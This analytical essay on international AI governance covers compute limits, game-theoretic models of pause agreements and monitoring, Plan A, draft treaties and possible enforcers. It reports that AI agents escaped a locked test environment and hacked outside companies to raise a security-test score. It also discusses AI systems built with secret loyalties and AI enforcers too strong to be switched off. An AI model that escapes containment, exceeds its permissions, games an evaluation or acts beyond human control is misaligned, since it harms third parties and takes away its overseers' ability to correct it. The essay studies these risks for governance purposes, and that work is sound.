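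Phones and home computers are not yet a practical way around restrictions on AI chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest training run spread across many sites has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. The essay cites an estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could organize in secret. But if the requirement halved every year, then after ten years training a model of today's standard would take only about one device in 10,000 to 20,000.

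### Gan's agreement clock

Growing compute can weaken an agreement even if nobody improves an algorithm. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that pause AI development while the world keeps building data centers. One country starts six months behind the other. In Gan's baseline, if only the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to close the six-month gap, because about 81% of its progress at first comes from copying the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

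Let u be the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, its catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by

(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

When u is 3.9, this doubles the lead. When there is no copying, the catch-up time equals the lead.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that cheats can close it. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so a secret project's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months, which gives the leader less than half the original time to respond, even though its lead looks the same.

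Gan then asks when the two countries would keep such an agreement. Each values survival at 1 and full control of the future at another 4, and expects half of that control under either a pause or a race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. All of these numbers are illustrative, and they give the four payoffs:

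- C, for mutual restraint, is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5.
- T, for an unanswered breakout, is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2.
- R, for a race, is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8, or 1.0.
- S, for waiting while the rival advances, is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2, or 0.6.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country would cheat if nobody were watching. If the rival notices in time, it restarts its own program and both get R. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when the chance of timely detection is at least

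(T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2,

or about 32%. Inspectors could miss two breakouts in three and still deter a government that weighs its chances this way.

The chance of timely detection depends on how hard inspectors look and how long they have. If they would discover a violation at an average rate of m findings per month, the chance of at least one finding in n months is 1 − e^(−mn). This reaches 32% when

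m ≥ 0.383/n,

where 0.383 is ln((T − R)/(C − R)), Gan's measure of the temptation to cheat, and n is the response window. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. In the example, monitoring that produces m findings per month costs each country 27m. Each country gains C − R, or 1.5, by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. Both conditions can hold only while the response window is at least 6.9 months.

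| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring (a race pays 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a great deal:

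| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Cannot start |

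Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, which raises the payoff C from 2.5 to 2.6 without changing the other payoffs. The model stops applying at month 31.8, because the pause is due to end after 36 months and a breakout started after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ends.

These dates do not forecast how long a treaty would last. The model shows only when cooperation is possible, and the two countries would still have to trust each other enough to choose it. Racing remains an equilibrium throughout, because a country that expects its rival to advance gets 1.0 by racing and can do no better by holding back, even if it notices the breakout in time.

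Deterring a breakout also takes much less monitoring than preventing one. With just enough monitoring to deter, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings per month. By Gan's formula, this would impose a burden of 5.2 on each country, more than three times what it gains by cooperating. An agreement could therefore satisfy Gan's conditions and still fail badly if one leader misjudged the odds.

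The result depends heavily on what counts as winning. Gan counts the follower as the winner once it passes the frozen leader. But in the same example, if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader noticed nothing for 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower's lead matters only if the follower can use it before then, for example in an attack.

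Fear of catastrophe can also make the agreement harder to keep. Gan's takeoff scenario puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%, compared with 40% in the game. At that level, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the danger of a race, which makes the threat believable. With these risks, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

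The direction of the main result is more reliable than any of the dates. If capability stays fixed while compute grows, a later breakout takes less time. Governments can respond by making inspection cheaper, stopping the growth of compute, or ending the pause before the breakout time gets too short.

### Calls to pace development

The mildest proposals of 2026 would slow AI without setting a limit on it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to protect itself. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called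 "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September and urged companies to slow down. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) calls this a speed limit on AI building AI and says that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

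A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such steps a year, however fast the models could improve one another. It is easier to keep than a halt because nobody has to give up the benefits of more advanced AI. But the wait has no end date, and one country's rule does not bind its rivals.

Gan tests a similar rule, which makes researchers work with an older model for a fixed number of months. In the illustrative scenario, the rule cuts the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But if a rival is racing, the chance of catastrophe worldwide rises from 80% to 87%, because the rival draws close just as both countries' systems become most dangerous. This assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both countries keep going until they finish, the rule slightly lowers the worldwide risk, from 99% to 97%.

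A limit on the share of compute spent on research does better in the same scenario. Assuming the first company to finish ends the danger, the worldwide risk falls from 80% to 41% if companies spend 5% of their compute on making models more capable and 25% on safety. The rule spreads the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls at the most dangerous stage.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less to copy or steal. Gan's model already allows for copying, so this effect reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Pacing at home seems most useful as preparation for an agreement, because it gives a government practice in monitoring its own companies.

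### Plan A and its reasons for an exit

Lifland and several coauthors also worked on a much more ambitious proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They raise a shared limit on AI capability together, pause in 2035 at the level of the best human experts, and go on to superintelligence in 2040. Without the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario. In Axios' *First look* (2026), coauthor Thomas Larsen describes the aim as spreading a single year of development over perhaps a decade.

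*Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, explains how the agreement would work without trust. The two governments would control the supply of new chips together, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million leading chips, so the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000. They expect about a million, or 5%, to stay unaccounted for, so the 98.5% estimate looks optimistic.

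The same essay gives three main reasons to finish within a decade or two:

- Agreements between rivals tend to fall apart, as arms control treaties have.
- A secret project using the missing 1.5% could eventually succeed, although the AI Futures Project thinks it would need more than a decade.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, anybody could be hiding one.

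It adds that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers remain possible during any delay, and that advanced AI might help prevent them. At some point, the remaining risk from AI would be smaller than the risk of waiting.

In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors gives numbers for two of these reasons. They see about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by then. If the second risk were spread evenly over the 11 years from 2029, it would be about 6% a year. At that rate, the deal would have a 21% chance of lasting 25 years and a 4% chance of lasting 50. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team is still substantially uncertain about secret projects.

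Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote Plan A, makes a more general argument about secret projects in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If a hidden project with a tiny share of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the companies that now hold most of the compute could do so in months. Anyone who fears the hidden project should therefore fear having no agreement even more.

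That is a good reason to prefer an agreement to a race, but it doesn't show that the agreement would last. During a pause, the large projects stop while the hidden one continues, so even a slow project can eventually pass them. Kokotajlo answers that Plan A can adjust the speed of the open projects to keep them ahead. This is an advantage of a managed agreement over a fixed halt, but it works only if governments are willing to move faster than they would if safety were their only concern.

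Plan A's exit in 2040 also depends on researchers having solved alignment by then. If they have not, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone, and he relies on vast numbers of expert-level AI systems to speed up the work. If that failed, Plan A would become a long halt in a world with far more compute than when it began.

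### Whether anyone would destroy the compute

Kokotajlo says that with the extra compute, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might need only a month if the deal broke down in 2033. Plan A is therefore meant to eliminate the new compute if the deal fails. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Each country could also build its new data centers near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. Either government could then destroy the other's new compute without bombing the other's home territory. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

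In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson compares the stockpile of compute to firewood piled inside a city that is trying to control a fire. Under the Plan A scenario's assumptions, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes AI improve itself about five times faster. A transition that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. One reader objected in the article's discussion that some experiments take a week however many chips you have, so the acceleration must have a limit. That makes a transition of less than a day hard to believe, but a few weeks would still be much shorter than the response window Gan's example requires.

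Davidson doubts that anyone could detect a violation and destroy the compute so quickly, and doubts even more that anyone would choose to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Here, a country that punishes a breakout expects to lose its own data centers in return, so fear of retaliation protects the violator. The punishing country would also have to destroy its rival's chip factories and many of its robots to prevent it from rebuilding, and by then chip factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

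Kokotajlo replies that destroying the compute should mean a heavy loss for any government that does it, so that none does it over a tariff. If a rival were about to take over the world, the others would accept that loss, and they would handle smaller disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He concedes that if the danger seemed real but unlikely, they might hesitate and let the rival go ahead. He still thinks that would be safer than the present race, because everybody would have had years to study the systems.

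As AI becomes more valuable, a country loses more by destroying the compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would lose 100 units if a rival's breakout succeeded and 10 if it destroyed the compute. It should act once it sees more than a 10% chance that the breakout will succeed. If its economy later depends so heavily on AI that destroying the compute would lose it 60, it should wait until the chance exceeds 60%. The threat therefore gets weaker every year, and the country also has less time to carry it out.

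The two sides would not lose equally either. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040. Each country also stores some older chips that its rival cannot destroy, but China's stored chips provide only a tenth as much compute as the United States' do. China would therefore fall further behind if it carried out its threat. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems destroy the data centers automatically, which would remove the hesitation but give those systems the power of an enforcer.

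*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A explains in detail how governments could see and destroy each other's compute, but gives them no procedure for making decisions together. Two governments that disagreed about whether a new method was safe could rely on little except persuasion, sanctions and threats to destroy each other's compute.

### Freezing chips or freezing algorithms

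Davidson would rather countries stop building chips and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. If the deal then broke down, a country that wanted to race with more compute would first have to build the data centers, giving its rivals time to respond. Governments could also change their minds more easily. They can allow new data centers later if algorithms prove too dangerous, but would find it very hard to demolish data centers that their economies already depend on.

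Kokotajlo is sympathetic and calls this a reasonable alternative. His main objection is that a government can destroy a chip but can't make people forget an algorithm. More compute could also make safer designs practical. A world with plenty of chips could still run an AI system that reasons in readable text, even if it needed ten times as much compute as one that doesn't.

Each plan lets one of the two trends continue. Under Plan A, growing compute makes an open breakout faster. Under Davidson's alternative, better algorithms allow a secret project to be smaller, and algorithms leak more easily than chips. Davidson suggests favoring algorithms that work only at a very large scale, so that a small project would gain little by stealing them. If researchers can find such algorithms, the alternative seems more stable, because it keeps an open breakout slow without helping a secret one much.

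### A halt with no date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 would try to stop both trends. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these suggested limits:

| Computing operations used in training | Rule |
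|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think the research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. People could keep using existing AI.

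The ban on research matters because better algorithms would undermine the limits. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year (an invented rate), a run small enough to need no approval could match an initially prohibited run in less than seven years. If it halved every three years, this would take about 20 years. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under inspection. Scher and colleagues say that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that further advances in AI would make it less effective.

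The treaty would end when conditions allow, which might take decades. The conditions could include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, broad agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The proposals therefore end in very different ways:

| Proposal | What ends the restraint | What happens if alignment stays unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing, since development continues at a limited speed | Companies eventually reach superintelligence anyway, unless governments step in |
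| Plan A | Success in alignment research, which the scenario places around 2040 | The pause continues, with much more compute in the world |
| Draft treaty | Proof that superintelligence would be safe | The halt continues, with compute and research still restricted |

Ending restraint when a condition is met is safer than ending it on a set date, because the date can arrive before anybody knows how to proceed safely. But people can argue about whether a condition has been met, and a government that expects to win a race has a reason to accept weak evidence. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators under Plan A will approve something dangerous by mistake, which could also happen under the draft treaty.

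### How long a halt should last

Several people in the discussion of *AI 2040* want a much longer halt than Plan A's. One favors either a shutdown aimed at gaining more than 25 years, or heavy restrictions on compute while research on algorithms continues, which might gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Another thinks alignment may be further beyond present science than a moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks, and would use the extra time to raise human intelligence so that wiser people could decide what to build.

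One of Plan A's authors replied that raising the intelligence of whole populations would take well over 30 years, and that a small group of exceptionally intelligent people might race faster. A long halt could leave the world better prepared in other ways, such as through better public understanding or reliable lie detectors, but it could also leave the world worse prepared. The author still considers a full shutdown a serious option that might even be better than Plan A. Kokotajlo says he might switch to supporting a shutdown if it turned out to be more feasible and stable.

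So the disagreement is largely about how quickly agreements break down. Suppose governments had to set the length of a halt in advance, and researchers had a 40% chance of solving alignment within 10 years and an 80% chance within 30. The table shows the chance that the halt lasts its full length and researchers solve alignment before it ends. The inputs are invented, except the 6% yearly risk, which is roughly what the estimate for Plan A implies.

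| Yearly chance that the halt collapses | 10-year halt | 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 59% |
| 3% | 29% | 32% |
| 6% | 22% | 13% |

Whether the longer halt is much better or much worse depends on how durable agreements are. Gan's clock suggests that the yearly risk would rise as compute grew, which favors a short halt. But supporters of a long halt would also stop compute from growing, so their halt might break down more slowly than Plan A. Plan A's 50% estimate can't settle the question because it describes a different agreement.

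Research is harder to stop than construction. One commenter wants to treat AI research like work on nuclear weapons, with security clearances, criminal penalties for publishing, and Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. They expect open research to find an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superintelligence. Kokotajlo answers that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but he is open to stricter limits if governments would accept them.

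Another participant asked what would happen if researchers found such an algorithm anyway. Both governments would know about it, and each could run it secretly. The agreement would then last only if each feared losing control of a superintelligence enough to leave the algorithm alone, even while suspecting the other of running it. The commenter conceded that this would be very bad news and defended the restrictions as a way to delay it.

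## Whether an enforcer would itself stay restrained

When two governments both know how to build a superintelligence, peace depends on both of them continuing to choose not to. A single enforcer strong enough to stop anyone else from breaking the rules could take that choice away from them. But nobody could stop the enforcer from using its strength to take territory, wealth or permanent rule, so peace would then depend on the enforcer's own restraint.

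Relying on one enforcer leaves fewer parties able to break the arrangement, and so fewer chances of a breach. But even if the enforcer had only a 1% chance of abusing its power each year (an invented figure), the chance that it would do so at least once in a century would be about 63%.

The enforcer would also lack the usual reason to keep its word, which is the fear of losing later cooperation. It could cheat and still compel the others to cooperate, so even if it valued future cooperation, it would not need to hold back to secure it.

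### The argument that rivalry must end

The case for an enforcer starts from doubt that armed rivals can coexist forever. If no power ever prevailed, hostile states would keep building better weapons and better AI century after century, and would eventually take both into space. For that to continue, either nobody could ever gain a lead large enough to disarm the others, or everybody who gained one would have to choose not to use it. People who find both unlikely expect one power to win military control of the world. Most of them do not mean a full world government, which Bertrand Russell named early in the nuclear age as one of three possible outcomes. Countries would run their own affairs but could not build terrible weapons or more powerful AI.

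The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how such a contest might end. In their simplest version, the first AI system able to attack all its potential rivals does so as soon as it can, and the next one prepares a defense. A single power wins if

attack time < lag + defense time,

where the lag is how far the defender is behind. Suppose that preparing an attack takes about 6 days, preparing a defense takes 3, and the lag is 60. A single power is then almost certain to win. If the attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15, the chance is only about 0.3%. (These values are illustrative.) The defender can therefore lose even if defending is quicker than attacking, because it starts later.

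A defender that survives one contest may face another when someone invents a new weapon. If each new generation of weapons gave the leader a 2% chance of winning outright (an invented figure), there would be a 64% chance that some power would win within 50 generations. This is the strongest support for the claim that rivalry must end, but it assumes that the chance never falls toward zero.

The argument also assumes that a dominant power would keep its position. Suppose, using invented rates, that a world of several powers has a 1% chance per year of coming under one power. If that power had a 0.1% chance per year of losing its position, the world would be under a single power about 91% of the time in the long run. If the chance of losing it were 4% per year, that share would fall to 20%. The United States had no military equal in 2000, but its lead was much smaller a generation later, so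 past dominance looks closer to the 4% case. Supporters of the argument reply that AI could make dominance last much longer.

The historical evidence is mixed. When the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 states, and by one count only about seven share its territory now. But no state has absorbed all the others, despite almost four centuries of attempts.

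Some people who expect a single power think it could also arise peacefully, if war between great powers became as hard to imagine as war between France and Germany is today. That example seems to support their critics. France and Germany each have an army, and they stay at peace because neither would gain by attacking the other.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several powers to one, at least when the powers are AI systems acting on their own. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A lone winner would then have a 10% chance of being friendly, whereas about a tenth of the systems in a large population would be friendly, and humans could form coalitions with them. They concede that humans might die in the crossfire if the systems fought constantly. Their argument also depends on the systems' values being independent, because many systems might be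 no safer than one if every developer used the same flawed training method.

### What a bid for dominance could provoke

Even if one power will eventually prevail, a government that tries to become that power may provoke a war. Russia, for example, might fear that American AI would soon be able to find its missile submarines. It could sabotage American data centers to test how the United States responded, then fire conventional missiles at them, and finally threaten a limited nuclear strike. Supporters of AI deterrence guess that even a state with AGI would need more than three to five years to disarm a nuclear rival, which would give the rival plenty of time to notice the danger and act.

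Ordinary dominance may not be enough to enforce restraint. At the height of its power, the United States could not prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. An enforcer would have to watch every country for secret AI projects and disable the arsenal of any nuclear power that refused to cooperate, perhaps with bee-sized drones that cut the wires of its missiles.

Even with strong defenses, people might still want an enforcer. If living in bunkers were the only protection against diseases engineered by a small country, people would probably prefer to stop that country from making them. But an enforcer that could do this everywhere would be much stronger than any state in history, and that much harder to restrain.

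### Four kinds of enforcer

An enforcer could fail because a faction seizes it, its leaders change their minds, an outside interest captures it, or the values of its AI systems slowly drift.

| Enforcer | What could stop a coup | What could stop a change of heart | What could stop capture | What could stop drift in AI values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Soldiers and officials who refuse orders | Elections and courts | A free press and rival parties | Its own engineers |
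| Coalition | Members that keep their own forces | Members' power to destroy one another's compute | Members with conflicting interests | AI systems from different countries that check one another |
| International body | Member states' off switches | Fixed terms and limited powers | A minority of members able to halt its work | Outside monitoring of everything its AI does |
| AI systems | Their control of the weapons | Their refusal to let anyone revoke the treaty | Audits of their training before they take over | Only the systems themselves, unless people can still shut them down |

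Most of the safeguards in the upper three rows depend on people noticing an abuse and being able to resist it, and advanced AI could make both harder.

### Coups inside a leading state

Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which AI could remove this need:

- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. For example, an army might train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.
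- Developers could build in secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached military robots.
- A few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into an army's existing robots.

Suppose a coup needs a thousand soldiers, and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it (an invented figure). If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.7%. If copies of one AI model control a thousand robots instead, the copies will probably all act the same way, so the chance that none exposes it could be 99.5%.

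Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers lowers the risk only if the loyal parts of the army can stop a disloyal one. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance (an invented figure) of having built in a secret loyalty. If a coup needs robots from at least two of them, the risk is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. If robots from any one supplier are enough, the risk rises to 14%. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

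Forethought also advises governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. This complicates the case for making a leading state the enforcer, since a coup there could give the plotters control of the rest of the world as well. A powerful leader might also remove the safeguards before seizing power. Forethought's best hope is that powerful people will agree to strong safeguards now, while none of them knows who could stage a coup and who would be its victim.

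### A coalition whose members watch one another

A coalition has an advantage over a single state, because each member has a reason to resist a takeover by another. Plan A, the proposal for a managed agreement between the United States and China, depends on this. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and the others can see whether it does so properly.

But members could also join forces against everyone else. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if several countries had equally good AI, a dozen chief executives and three presidents might form an oligarchy. He therefore wants AI companies to publish how they train their systems, so outsiders can look for secret loyalties. If the government alone could see the training, the president might be the one giving secret orders.

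Openness has a price, because secret projects can use what companies publish. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, offers these estimates:

| Policy | Safety information that reaches the public | Progress a secret project could use |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their training code and algorithms | 90% | 38% |
| Isolated auditors publish redacted reports | 40% | 24% |
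| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 0% | 7% |

The figures are guesses, but the conflict seems real, because the openness that helps the public watch the enforcer also helps cheats evade it.

Kokotajlo concedes that openness would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, so he would also give citizens honest AI advisers and an income from the AI economy, and restrict AI that is extremely good at persuasion. These measures could make citizens harder to fool or starve into submission. They would do less to stop a president who had robots and no longer needed the citizens' consent.

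A coalition would also have to deal with countries that refused to join. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If each had an independent 90% chance (an invented figure) of giving them up in return for guaranteed sovereignty and a generous share of the new wealth, the chance that all nine would agree would be 39%. The coalition would then have to live with the holdouts' weapons or disable them, and a failed attempt could start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent.

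Plan A's supporters think the world would still be in danger under a coalition. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, but only 50% for a crude slowdown that relies on harsh limits on compute. The 15% and 95% figures are compatible because governments could adopt the plan but carry it out badly.

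### An international body with off switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy proposes building the checks into an institution. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's advanced chips in a few monitored sites and develop AI there. It could use the most advanced systems only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defenses, and would share the resulting technology with its members. It would start with a strong executive and hand back more control as trust grew.

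Members would have several ways to stop the organization. With enough votes, they could pause AI development against its wishes, and a minority of perhaps 30% could switch off its chips remotely. As a last resort, any state with suitable missiles could destroy its data centers, which would be built far from cities for this reason.

The low threshold makes it difficult for the organization to buy off enough members to protect itself. Suppose there are 20 members, and when a real abuse occurs each has an independent 50% chance of noticing it and voting to switch off the chips. Suppose also that each has a 10% chance of voting that way during a false alarm. (Both figures are invented.)

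| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a real abuse | Chance of a shutdown during a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 98% | 1.1% |
| 12 of 20 (60%) | 25% | Almost zero |

A minority veto works well in this example because the members judge independently. If six allies always voted together, they could threaten a shutdown whenever they wanted a larger share of the compute. If the organization could mislead all 20 members with the same false report, there might be no votes for a shutdown.

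The missiles do not depend on votes or reports, but they would work only while the organization remained weak enough for its members to attack it. A rule would forbid the organization from using AI to make itself invulnerable, but because it would hold the best AI in the world, obeying this rule would be voluntary restraint. Members would also become less willing to destroy the data centers as their economies came to depend on them, the same problem Davidson sees in Plan A.

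The strategy is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority after World War II. France proposed it in May 1950, and its institutions were working by the summer of 1952. This shows that recent enemies can create a strong common authority quickly. But the United States and China might be giving up a plausible route to dominating the world, which none of the six countries was.

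Getting other countries to join could also be dangerous. Under the strategy, European countries would announce that AI development outside a common framework threatens them, and would prepare escalating responses, from trade restrictions to missile strikes. The aim is to persuade others to cooperate long before anyone fires a missile, but the proposal expresses doubt about whether this would do more good than harm.

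### Handing the treaty to AI systems

Governments could instead let AI systems enforce a treaty between them. For the peace to be stable, the systems would have to be too strong for people to defeat, so that a government that changed its mind could not switch them off or leave the treaty. In return, the systems would have a narrow mandate, such as stopping anyone from building a superintelligence or other terrible weapons, and stopping the major powers from invading one another.

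According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Plan A leads to such a handover in about 2040, once people are certain that the AI is fully aligned. *Introducing Plan A* explains that AI would take over the "sovereignty layer" of government, while people kept the "policy layer". A president would still make everyday decisions, but if he tried to stage a coup or launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. Kokotajlo stresses that the handover, like the end of the pause, is optional.

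This arrangement copes better than the others with human leaders changing their minds, but it depends far more on how people train the AI. The secret loyalties that Forethought describes could survive until the handover, and after that nobody could remove them. Plan A's open research should make them harder to hide. Governments could also require approval from systems trained in different countries before any use of force. If each of two systems had a 10% chance of being disloyal (an invented figure), the chance that both were would be 1% if the causes were independent, but 10% if the disloyalty came from one flaw in a shared training method.

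A narrow mandate may also be broader than it looks. An order to prevent coups is easy to follow when tanks surround a parliament. But suppose a president postpones an election during an epidemic, the courts disagree about whether this is legal, and the opposition calls it a coup. The AI would have to interpret the constitution, and its decision would determine who governed. Similarly, an order to stop anyone from building a superintelligence could justify inspecting every computer in the world. Governments could settle many such cases in advance, but not all that would come up over several centuries.

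A commenter quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks the plan fails earlier, because millions of genius-level AI systems "will not remain within the bounds of your political order." Plan A replies that people would confine the systems to guarded data centers and have them watch one another until they had earned more trust. That is a reasonable start, but it offers no protection after the handover, when the systems control the weapons.

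### Keeping the peace and building successors

One view is that keeping the peace would require much less trust in AI than building a superintelligence. AI systems about as clever and well-meaning as an ordinary AI researcher might be good enough if they checked one another and remembered whom they served. We could trust some people to enforce a few simple rules even if there were a billion copies of them. It would be much riskier to ask those copies to design a more intelligent successor, which would design another, until the systems thought in ways that no human could follow.

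People who hold this view want a long pause once an enforcer exists. By then no rival could win a race, so the usual excuse for hurrying would be gone.

The opposing view is that the important decision has already been made by the time AI systems can overpower every army, because humanity then survives only if those systems allow it. Trustworthy systems would also be wise enough to refuse to build a dangerous successor, and a pause would not save anyone from untrustworthy ones.

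*Introducing Plan A* takes a position between these views, setting a higher bar for superintelligence than for the handover. Its scenario moves on to superintelligence soon after 2040, but only for the sake of the story. The paper holds that if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

Keeping the peace and building successors both require an AI that does not abuse its power, but building successors adds a chance of error with each generation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first systems have a 90% chance of being loyal and each generation has a 99% chance of designing the next one correctly. The chance that loyalty survives 50 generations is then 54%. Systems that only kept the peace could stay at 90%, which supports the case for a pause.

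But peacekeeping systems would also have to stay loyal for a long time. If their values had a 1% chance per year of drifting, they too would have only about a 61% chance of still being loyal after 50 years. Freezing their values might prevent drift, but would make it harder for them to learn from mistakes. And if a secret project came close to surpassing them, they would have to build a successor after all. So peacekeeping seems to be the easier task, as the first view holds, provided the enforcer controls enough compute that nobody can catch up with it.

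### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Reliably preventing an enforcer's values from drifting would create another danger, because bad values could be preserved too. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed instructions about almost any set of values perfectly. They add that institutions based on AGI could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an enforcer could uphold a fair treaty long after its human signatories had died, but it could also carry out a dictator's wishes for just as long.

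*What is lock-in* gives Riedel's definition of lock-in, which builds on Bostrom's term "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Under this definition, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time. Every safeguard that makes an enforcer more stable therefore brings the world closer to lock-in.

People might have little time to decide which values deserve to last. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* predicts that explosive technological progress will bring, in quick succession, many new ways to make an arrangement last. For example, the first division of the stars among nations or companies could shape who owns them from then on, even if the owners later traded some of them. The paper puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three.

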